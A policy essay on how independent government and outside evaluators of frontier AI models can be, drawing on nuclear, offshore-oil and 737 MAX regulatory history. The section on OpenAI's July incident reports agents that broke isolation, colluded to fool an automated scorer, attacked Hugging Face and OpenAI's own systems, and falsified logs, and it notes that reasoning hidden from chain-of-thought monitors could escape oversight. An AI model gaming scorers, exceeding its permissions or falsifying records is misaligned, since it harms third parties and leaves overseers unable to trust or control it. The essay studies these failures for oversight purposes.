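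Government testers need the developers' help. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed critique of an OpenAI plan, Khan (2026) writes that testing a frontier model requires access to the model, advanced methods and the developers' own talent, none of which the government currently has. She thinks the government could acquire them and test models on its own. That would be difficult on $10 million a year.

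Anthropic offered some of what was missing when the June restrictions ended. It promised computing power, staff to work beside the testers, and evaluations and tools that the government could use "across the field". So CAISSI might test OpenAI's models with methods written by Anthropic. This could cause problems even if Anthropic acts in good faith. Its researchers write tests for the dangers they have thought of, and they have probably trained their own models with those dangers in mind. A rival's model may do worse on the same tests without being more dangerous, and all the companies may miss a danger that Anthropic's researchers never considered.

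This problem is worse where nobody agrees how to measure a risk. Khan notes that no settled methods exist for testing loss of control or for measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development. She adds that OpenAI wants CAISI to develop these methods with the companies being measured. The developer usually knows the most about the subject, so it will tend to shape the test. Khan would require public notice and comment before the government changes binding rules, so that outsiders could at least object.

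Recruitment creates a similar difficulty. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a developer, and others may want to. A tester who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason not to annoy it. If the government refused to hire anyone with such ties, it would lose much of the expertise it needs. Ordinary ethics rules can reduce the risk. Testers can stay out of reviews of a former employer's models, wait before joining a company they have tested, and sell their shares, although Burns lost his job despite having sold his.

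The companies also lobby for the unit that tests them. In June OpenAI called for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the unit's testing and its relationships with leading companies. OpenAI may be sincere, and many independent experts agree that the unit is short of money. But the company also had a commercial reason to prefer a civilian unit it already knew. Analysts told the Journal that developers might worry that security officials would call a model risky and slow its release.

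### Who tests first, Washington or London?

A second government can check the first one's tests, but the United States appears to be making this harder. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a Politico report that ONCD, Cairncross's office, had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Neither company answered ITPro's questions.

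The request reportedly delays British testing without banning it. But if the American review lasts until launch day, British testers get no chance to find flaws before the public has the model.

Two cases raise some doubt about the official's description of a settled policy. UK AISI helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. American testers may have gone first in those cases and finished in time, or the policy may have become stricter over the summer.

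Anthropic had already left UK AISI out of the tests of Mythos 5.1, which it released to approved partners on 1 September. According to ITPro, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access at the time. British officials quoted in the Financial Times suspected a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

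A simpler explanation may be that Lutnick had kept the right to bring back June's licence requirement for Mythos 5, so a cautious company might keep the next Mythos model at home without being asked. This is an inference that neither the company nor the US government has publicly confirmed.

UK AISI avoids an important conflict of interest that CAISSI has. The British government does not decide who may use Fable 5 or GPT-6, so its testers have no access decision of their own to defend. The institute has roughly $80 million a year, if the Associated Press comparison is right, and still publishes some of its results. Its findings on an American model would be good evidence of whether CAISSI had been too harsh or too lenient.

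But the institute has conflicts of interest too. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI companies to Britain, and the government has signed agreements with American developers about using their models in public services. The institute depends even more than CAISI does on developers' goodwill, because no British law obliges them to hand over an unreleased model. If Washington can also decide when the institute gets one, British officials have another reason to tone down any criticism in their findings. In its reply to ITPro, the institute stressed how closely it works with the US government and with both companies, and did not criticise the reported request.

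### Proposals to put CAISI into law

Several members of Congress want to establish the centre in law so that a president or Commerce Secretary could not eliminate it through a reorganisation alone. On 25 June, the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do this and authorise funding for the centre, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had published a broader draft earlier that month. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would put existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years.

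OpenAI and Anthropic both support a federal role in testing that is set in law, but they want the tester to have different powers. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer would have to let CAISI evaluate a model before release, but CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Khan points out that such a rule is only as strong as CAISI's ability to finish on time. A company could benefit if the tester was respected but short of staff. Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. This would protect the public better if the tests are good, but it would also make a biased test far more damaging. The government would therefore need to provide clear criteria and a right of appeal, both of which were missing in June.

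On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would give the main role to the NSA. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the rules, and developers would have to give the NSA their models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review them, with a possible 30-day extension, and release would generally depend on the developer following its recommendations. As in OpenAI's plan, the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

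The NSA has security clearances and technical skill that CAISI can't easily match. But under this bill, the same agency would test the models, in effect control access to them, and probably use them. Because so much of the NSA's work is secret, outsiders would find it harder to notice if one of these roles influenced another.

A law that only confirmed the centre's existence would leave its director working under a Commerce Secretary who can restrict models through BIS. To separate testing from the power to restrict models, Congress could give the director a fixed term, require the centre to publish its conclusions, and require any official who restricts a model against the testers' advice to explain why in writing. It could also move the centre out of the Commerce Department.

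Lawmakers from both parties have shown some interest in clearer rules. At the July hearing, the Democrat Gregory Meeks objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies, and the Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. Even with control of both chambers, Democrats will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects frontier model safety to be on the agenda but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

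## What happened when one agency both promoted and policed a technology?

Three US agencies have lost a dual mandate to promote and police an industry, each after a fatal accident or a collapse in public trust. The mixed duties explain only part of each failure, and similar problems returned after the reforms. The most useful case for AI is the Boeing 737 MAX, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved two decades after losing its promotional role. Much of the trouble there came from limits on which Boeing employees could speak to the FAA.

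### Nuclear power

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations while also licensing and inspecting those stations. It also built the country's nuclear weapons and ran research on new reactors.

The commission's best-documented failure concerned emergency cooling. If a large pipe in a reactor breaks, backup water has to reach the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, most of that water escaped through the break. The commission issued interim rules that let licensing continue, then held hearings for more than a year. Some of the government's own experts testified that they doubted the rules were strict enough. The division that developed new reactors also controlled much of the money for safety research, and it gave higher priority to the next type of reactor than to doubts about the existing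 one.

This is fairly good evidence that promotion affected safety work, because the same managers set priorities for both. But no commercial reactor had harmed the public, so nobody can point to an accident that a separate regulator would have prevented. Congress had another motive for the split, since it wanted an agency to develop new energy sources after the 1973 oil embargo.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave licensing and inspection to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and most other work to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Congress specified that both should have adequate technical resources and gave the NRC its own research office.

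The staff who moved to the NRC brought old habits with them. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that some of the promotional attitude had survived at the NRC. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's steel lid. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection, and the agency's inspector general concluded that it did so largely to save the owner money.

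### Offshore oil

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service in 1982. The service leased seabed to oil companies, collected royalties and inspected the rigs. It brought in billions of dollars a year, which gave its leaders a strong reason to keep drilling going.

On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers and releasing oil for 87 days. The national commission that investigated put most of the blame on BP and its contractors. It also found that the service lacked the money and petroleum engineers to supervise deepwater drilling. Just before the blowout, the crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them. The service had no rule requiring that test or explaining how to carry it out.

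The scandals that made the agency notorious are weaker evidence. Interior's inspector general reported that inspectors in Louisiana had taken gifts from oil companies, and that one had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with that company. But those inspectors worked in a different office from the one that oversaw BP's well. Nobody has shown that a gift or a revenue target led an official to approve something unsafe on the Deepwater Horizon.

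The national commission made a more indirect argument, that successive governments liked the revenue and neglected oversight. That is plausible, but a separate safety agency with the same small budget would also have been short of engineers.

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar split the service into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. All three still reported to the Interior Secretary, who remained responsible for developing the country's offshore oil. The national commission had asked Congress for a more independent safety agency whose director would serve a fixed term, but Congress did not create one. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the safety bureau still used pre-disaster procedures for some of its work.

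### Aviation before the 737 MAX

In 1958 Congress made the FAA responsible for both air safety and the growth of civil aviation. A fire in the cargo hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that one cause was the FAA's failure to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds. Years earlier, the board had recommended both, and the FAA had decided they were not worth the cost. Its promotional duty may have influenced that decision, but an agency responsible only for safety would also have had to weigh costs.

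Congress removed the promotional duty later that year. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they wanted to correct a public perception and did not expect the FAA to work differently. Another section of the law still requires the head of the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

The reform also left delegated certification in place. For more than 50 years, the FAA has let manufacturers' employees do part of the work of certifying that aircraft meet the safety rules.

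### How Boeing's employees acted for the regulator

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both carried MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single external sensor. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The fullest account of how the FAA came to approve the aircraft is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. About 1,500 Boeing employees checked designs and approved test results on the FAA's behalf as "authorized representatives". Boeing paid and supervised them. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers,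 or one engineer for more than 60 representatives.

The FAA is supposed to delegate routine matters and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself. In 2013 it had delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, including safety documents on MCAS that it had initially kept for itself.

Companies also paid people to do this work under the older system. A reform that began in 2005 changed who chose these people and whom they talked to. Previously, the FAA appointed each one individually and gave them a regular contact at the agency. Under the new system, Boeing appointed its own representatives, and its managers and advisers handled most communication with the FAA. The FAA wanted this partly because its experts were getting too many enquiries. Representatives could still ask the FAA technical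 questions about how to show compliance with a rule, but an international team of regulators concluded that the arrangement prevented the representatives from freely raising concerns.

### What the FAA never heard

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes several occasions when representatives knew something important and the FAA did not.

- In 2013 a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training.
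- In 2016 another representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing decided that this broke no requirement and made minor adjustments, and nobody passed the question on.
- A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several representatives knew this but did not tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required them to.
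- In 2017 a representative knew that an alert about disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing went on delivering them.

Some representatives had raised concerns, but only with colleagues at Boeing, who explained them away. Fear may also have discouraged representatives from reporting problems. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee that they knew about the survey but did not consider pressure a significant issue.

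It is unclear how much of the disaster can be blamed on delegation. The committee thinks FAA engineers would probably have spotted the danger if they had fully understood MCAS. This is a reasonable judgement, but it is about something that never happened, and the FAA was also bad at sharing what it did know. When Boeing made MCAS more powerful in March 2016, FAA test pilots in Seattle learned of it through their test work. They didn't tell the office that oversaw Boeing or the group that dealt with pilot training, and both found out only after the first crash.

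The Transportation Department's inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established procedures, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. Delegation very probably made the failure more likely, but Boeing's design was the more direct cause. The FAA's old mandate to promote aviation explains little, since the agency had lost it 20 years earlier.

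### What the 2020 law changed

Congress kept delegation but tried to make the representatives more independent of their employer. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the FAA must now approve each new representative itself, within 30 days of an application. It can withdraw approval at any time and for any reason. The representative can appeal within the FAA but can't go to court.

A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a representative's work for the FAA now breaks the law and personally faces a civil penalty. The U.S. Code defines interference as "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as threats or harassment, or as assigning the representative other duties that conflict with the role. Quietly passing over a difficult engineer for promotion might not meet the first part of this definition.

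The law also restored some direct contact by requiring the FAA to assign its own safety specialists to advise and communicate with representatives, according to the copy of the statute on CustomsMobile. Companies must also run annual anonymous surveys about pressure and set up direct lines of communication with the FAA, according to Aviation Week's *New Protections In Place For FAA Designees*.

The complaint procedure is the weakest part. A representative has to report interference to an office at her own company, which investigates and then sends the complaint and its findings to the FAA. The company can therefore shape the first account the regulator reads. An expert panel set up under the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and temporary layoffs.

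More contact doesn't guarantee an independent test either. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of pilot reactions while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. Two months after the law passed, the Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* expressed doubt that the FAA's oversight could reliably identify the next serious risk at Boeing.

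### Is separation worth the cost?

Defenders of delegation argue that the people who understand an aircraft best work for the company that designed it. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post in favour of the practice, gives figures of about 400 certification engineers at the FAA and 40,000 or more engineers at Boeing. A regulator repeating all their work would need a far larger budget or much more time. US airlines also had an excellent safety record under this system, with one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, though delegation was only one of many possible causes.

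Aircraft certification at Boeing offers a modest test of whether company representatives do worse than government inspectors. After the crashes, the FAA took over issuing the final certificate confirming that each new 737 MAX is safe to operate. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued some of these certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that both found comparable quality, and gave the whole task back to Boeing from 20 July.

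This evidence supports delegating routine work, although everyone involved knew that the FAA was comparing the results. It is much weaker evidence about new designs. An inspector who signs off a finished 737 compares it with a design the FAA has already approved, whereas reviewing MCAS required someone to imagine what might go wrong. Testing a frontier model is more like reviewing MCAS.

Separation can also slow a regulator down, because the agency is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for new plants. The NRC did not approve construction of any new power reactor between its early years and 2012, and an executive order of May 2025 blamed the commission for the decline of American nuclear building. That is only partly fair, because utilities had been cancelling reactors since the 1970s as costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected.

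A separate agency does not automatically stay independent either. The NRC's decision on Davis-Besse came 27 years after the split. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's experts in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to answer. But a regulator that depends on one large company for information, and often for its future employees, can start to adopt the company's views, whatever its legal duties are.

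### What carries over to a small testing unit

CAISI does not license models, so it can't delegate that power to a developer's staff or take it back, as the FAA did with Boeing. It also collects no money from the companies. Its main conflict is that it reports to officials who both restrict models and promote the industry. Dividing such a small unit would mostly waste expertise. Moving it to another office in the same department might not help much either, since the offshore safety bureau still answered to the Interior Secretary after the split. The fixed term and published conclusions suggested earlier would probably do more, especially if the unit also had its own technical budget. The FAA's experience in 1996 also suggests that rewording a mission statement, in either direction, matters less than changing who reports to whom.

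The lesson about direct contact applies almost completely to AI testing. Testers should be able to choose which of a developer's employees they speak to, including the engineers who trained the model and the people who monitor it in daily use. If a policy team or a senior manager handles every question, the testers may learn only what the company thinks it has to disclose. Testers need some conversations without a manager present, and employees need a way to approach testers without being asked.

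The testers should also ask for more than proof that a model meets a list of requirements. Boeing's representatives kept quiet about the ten-second reaction partly because it wasn't on any list. A testing agreement could require the developer to report any result that alarmed its own staff, and any later change that might affect a completed government test. Since several agencies now test models, the agreement should name one official to receive this information. Otherwise the NSA might know about a change that CAISI doesn't, as happened between offices of the FAA.

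CAISI can't fine a manager who punishes an engineer for talking, so protection against such punishment would have to come from a contract or another law. California's SB 53 already bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who handle serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to a federal authority. It gives less protection to employees who raise ordinary doubts about a test, which is how most of the concerns about MCAS began.

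Restricting staff access to a model can hinder the same conversations, because an engineer who has lost access can describe a fault from memory but can't show it to the testers. Any exemption for staff who test and repair the model should therefore also cover anyone else the testers ask to speak with.

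## Can outside evaluators with access to a developer's staff and models be independent?

Outside evaluators have published conclusions that differ from a developer's own, but they depend on the developer for access. In November 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR, which had been given extensive access to Anthropic's internal data, publicly questioned one of the company's judgements about its models. But Anthropic had invited METR and could remove facts from what METR published.

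### What does each level of access reveal?

An evaluator who can only send prompts learns what a customer could get from the model. That is enough to find some faults, such as the Fable 5 jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found this way. But if the model refuses to write attack code, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the ability or a filter blocked the answer.

An evaluator can measure a model's abilities directly when its safeguards are switched off, as they often are for government testers. But this kind of access doesn't show what the model does over several days on the developer's own systems.

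Internal logs show what the model did in ordinary use. The most useful logs include the model's "chain of thought", the text it produces while working through a task, which often indicates why it took a particular step. Internal documents can show whether the company followed its own rules. However, the evaluator sees only what the company recorded and handed over.

Employees can explain what a log means and point out missing logs. They may also mention a worry that nobody wrote down, as Boeing's representatives might have if they had spoken more freely to the FAA. An interview is weaker evidence than a log of what happened on a particular day, and it is of little use if the employee is afraid to talk.

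### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests began communicating with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI asked two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside assessment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the joint investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, and the third is Redwood's chief scientist, then on contract to METR. OpenAI planned a two-day visit at the end of July but invited them back twice in August, for six days in total.

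The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, as well as logs from about 1,300 agents, including the raw chain of thought. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI also gave them GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters off to help analyse the data. They apparently couldn't run the unreleased research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

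The logs showed fairly clearly why the attack happened. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test. They worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. An evaluator who could only prompt the models would almost certainly have missed this behavior, because it took hundreds of agents and several days to develop.

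Who selected the logs mattered a lot. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 logs that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. That search could easily miss agents that read the messages but didn't join in. After the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 logs, including some they already had, from a broader search for any agent that had used the main message board.

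The interviews gave the investigators information they could not get from the logs. Several researchers said the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. One noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they took instructions from each other. The investigators couldn't follow this up because it was outside the agreed scope.

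OpenAI set the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July and left out earlier incidents during training, a later break-in by agents at OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the fixes address the cause, which could take weeks or months.

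OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, although the investigators could describe their general terms. Their private report to OpenAI included more than 100 verbatim extracts from the chain of thought, but OpenAI let them publish only 30 and made them paraphrase others. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had otherwise redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

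Wijk and colleagues disclosed other weaknesses. No one could read over a thousand very long logs in six days, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they often described the behaviour in the logs too charitably. About 5 per cent of the agents under investigation were also GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign that their own agents had lied to them, but could not rule it out.

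Some of the evidence may also have been false. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the logs, though every case the investigators found involved a small experiment and was easy to spot.

METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The more serious pressure came from the prospect of future work. Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but the footnote is direct evidence that an evaluator can feel pressure to be gentle without being paid.

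The investigation gave the public more information than OpenAI had disclosed. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, points out that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, contains almost no verbatim model reasoning. But a commenter on the forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The board can subpoena records and publish without an airline's permission.

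### The embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted them to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman called the idea good and promised that OpenAI would adopt it too.

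Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague.

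METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. One of its sources said Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

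Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on donors and public bodies, including UK AISI. It is less clear who can end METR's access, but Anthropic committed to it voluntarily, so the company can presumably withdraw it, subject to any notice period in their contract.

Two other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is due to test models and safeguards, but that work is at an early stage.

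Accenture is an odd choice of evaluator by Anthropic's own standard. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with its partner, and it may end up assessing safeguards it helped build.

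OpenAI had not presented a plan for embedded evaluators by mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware. No plan or appointment is known as of early December.

### Did better access change what METR published?

Two METR reviews of the same Anthropic risk report were published about two weeks apart. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote one of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

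The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This is good evidence that an embedded evaluator can disagree with its host in public, although Anthropic may not have minded the finding much, since its chief executive had already been warning about the same trend.

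Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions about risk. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's acknowledgement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed those conclusions, including an analysis of what might slow the acceleration of AI R&D. METR could disclose the redaction, which is better than silence, but readers have to trust its judgement on one of the main points in dispute.

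Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that the team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and that something will go unreviewed. OpenAI's experience supports his argument, since three people there needed AI agents to get through the records of a single incident.

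### Five tests of independence

An evaluator is more likely to be independent if the developer doesn't pay it, can't end its access and can't stop it from publishing. It also helps if testers can't move straight into a job at the company they are testing, and if the company's employees can talk to them without risking their jobs. The table applies these criteria to arrangements in use or due to start by the end of 2026.

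| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can end access | Right to publish | Movement of staff | Protection for employees who talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | No fee; about $400,000 in free use of models | OpenAI, which invited them for each visit | Yes, but OpenAI could redact anything non-public | No known limit | None known |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Probably Anthropic | Yes, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute | No known limit | Encouragement to share, but no known guarantee |
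| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not known | Probably Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's approval | No known limit | None known |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Not known, but the two are business partners | Probably Anthropic | More limited than METR's | No known limit | None known |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Probably each company | The company, since the accord isn't binding | No known guarantee | No known limit | None known |

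METR's arrangement with Anthropic does best, mainly because of its funding and its right to publish. None of the arrangements is known to do well on the last two tests, though a contract could address both fairly easily.

A strict ban on hiring from developers would be a mistake. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, and the organisation already struggles to find enough researchers. A waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have tested would harm METR's recruitment less. It would make the job somewhat less attractive but remove the most obvious reason to please a future employer.

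The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff. Privacy helps protect staff, but a manager may still guess who talked. The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 may not cover an engineer who tells METR about a badly designed test. The developer could promise in its contract not to punish anyone for answering an evaluator's questions, and let the evaluator publicly report any breach.

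### What can a law add?

The accord of 29 September adds little to these voluntary arrangements. Anthropic says it pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", but no agency supervises the accord, so no official has the job of rejecting an auditor who is too close to the company.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. This mostly solves the problem of developers withdrawing access, because a developer could change auditors but couldn't go without one. The threat of being replaced can still influence an auditor, so how auditors are chosen and why they can be dismissed matter as much as the requirement itself.

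Two California bills addressed the problem by focusing on auditors. One of them, AB 1405, would in its 2025 version have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register makes bad auditors easier to trace, but it doesn't change who pays them.

The 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. The attorney general would have considered each body's independence from the AI industry, and could have withdrawn approval if that independence was compromised. But certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits, so if they could choose which body to use, they would have had a reason to pick the most lenient one.

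Critics cited by Tom's Hardware compare private AI evaluators with accounting firms, which have had similar conflicts of interest. After the Enron scandal, Congress barred accountants from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It also barred a firm from auditing a client for a year if one of its auditors had left for a top finance job there. The client still pays for the audit. A comparable rule for AI would probably prevent Accenture from building safeguards for Anthropic and also assessing them.

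Amodei prefers to compare embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who also work inside the companies they examine. US banks fund much of their own supervision through fees to the regulator, but they can't remove an examiner for being difficult. Senior examiners generally must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. METR is more financially independent of the company it evaluates than a bank examiner is, and it can publish much more, since most bank examinations are confidential. Unlike an examiner, however, it has no legal right to be inside the company.

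Amodei now wants that right in law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation. To pass the tests above, such a law would have to let someone other than the developer appoint the evaluators, and allow their removal only for a stated reason. Otherwise, every developer would need to have evaluators but could choose agreeable ones.

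### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Every outsider with access to unreleased models is another person spies could target, and an evaluator who works with several developers could carry one company's secrets to another. According to Clubic, Anthropic gives the second reason for withholding the architecture of its models.

The evaluator METR (2026) disclosed two attacks. In March, thieves stole a key to its account for public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to get internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

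These incidents are a better argument for careful working arrangements than for keeping evaluators out. At Anthropic, METR's team uses company hardware, so sensitive files don't have to pass through METR's own systems. METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work. Evaluators rarely need to copy the weights. Six evaluators add little to the risk from a developer's own staff of thousands, and the developer could vet them the same way.

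Trade secrets are a harder problem because evaluators sometimes need to know them. One of Reuters' sources called this a key sticking point in the negotiations. For instance, to find out why OpenAI's research model behaved as it did, an investigator would have to know how OpenAI trained it, and OpenAI redacted some of those details. Architecture can matter too. If a new design let a model do more reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read the chain of thought would miss more, and an evaluator who didn't know about the design might trust those monitors too much.

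Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they are important to an assessment. That is reasonable, but it lets the company decide what is important, and an evaluator can't ask for details it doesn't know exist. A better rule would let the evaluator see anything relevant to a risk and restrict only what it publishes. The unredacted report could go to a government body bound to secrecy, which could judge whether each redaction was justified.
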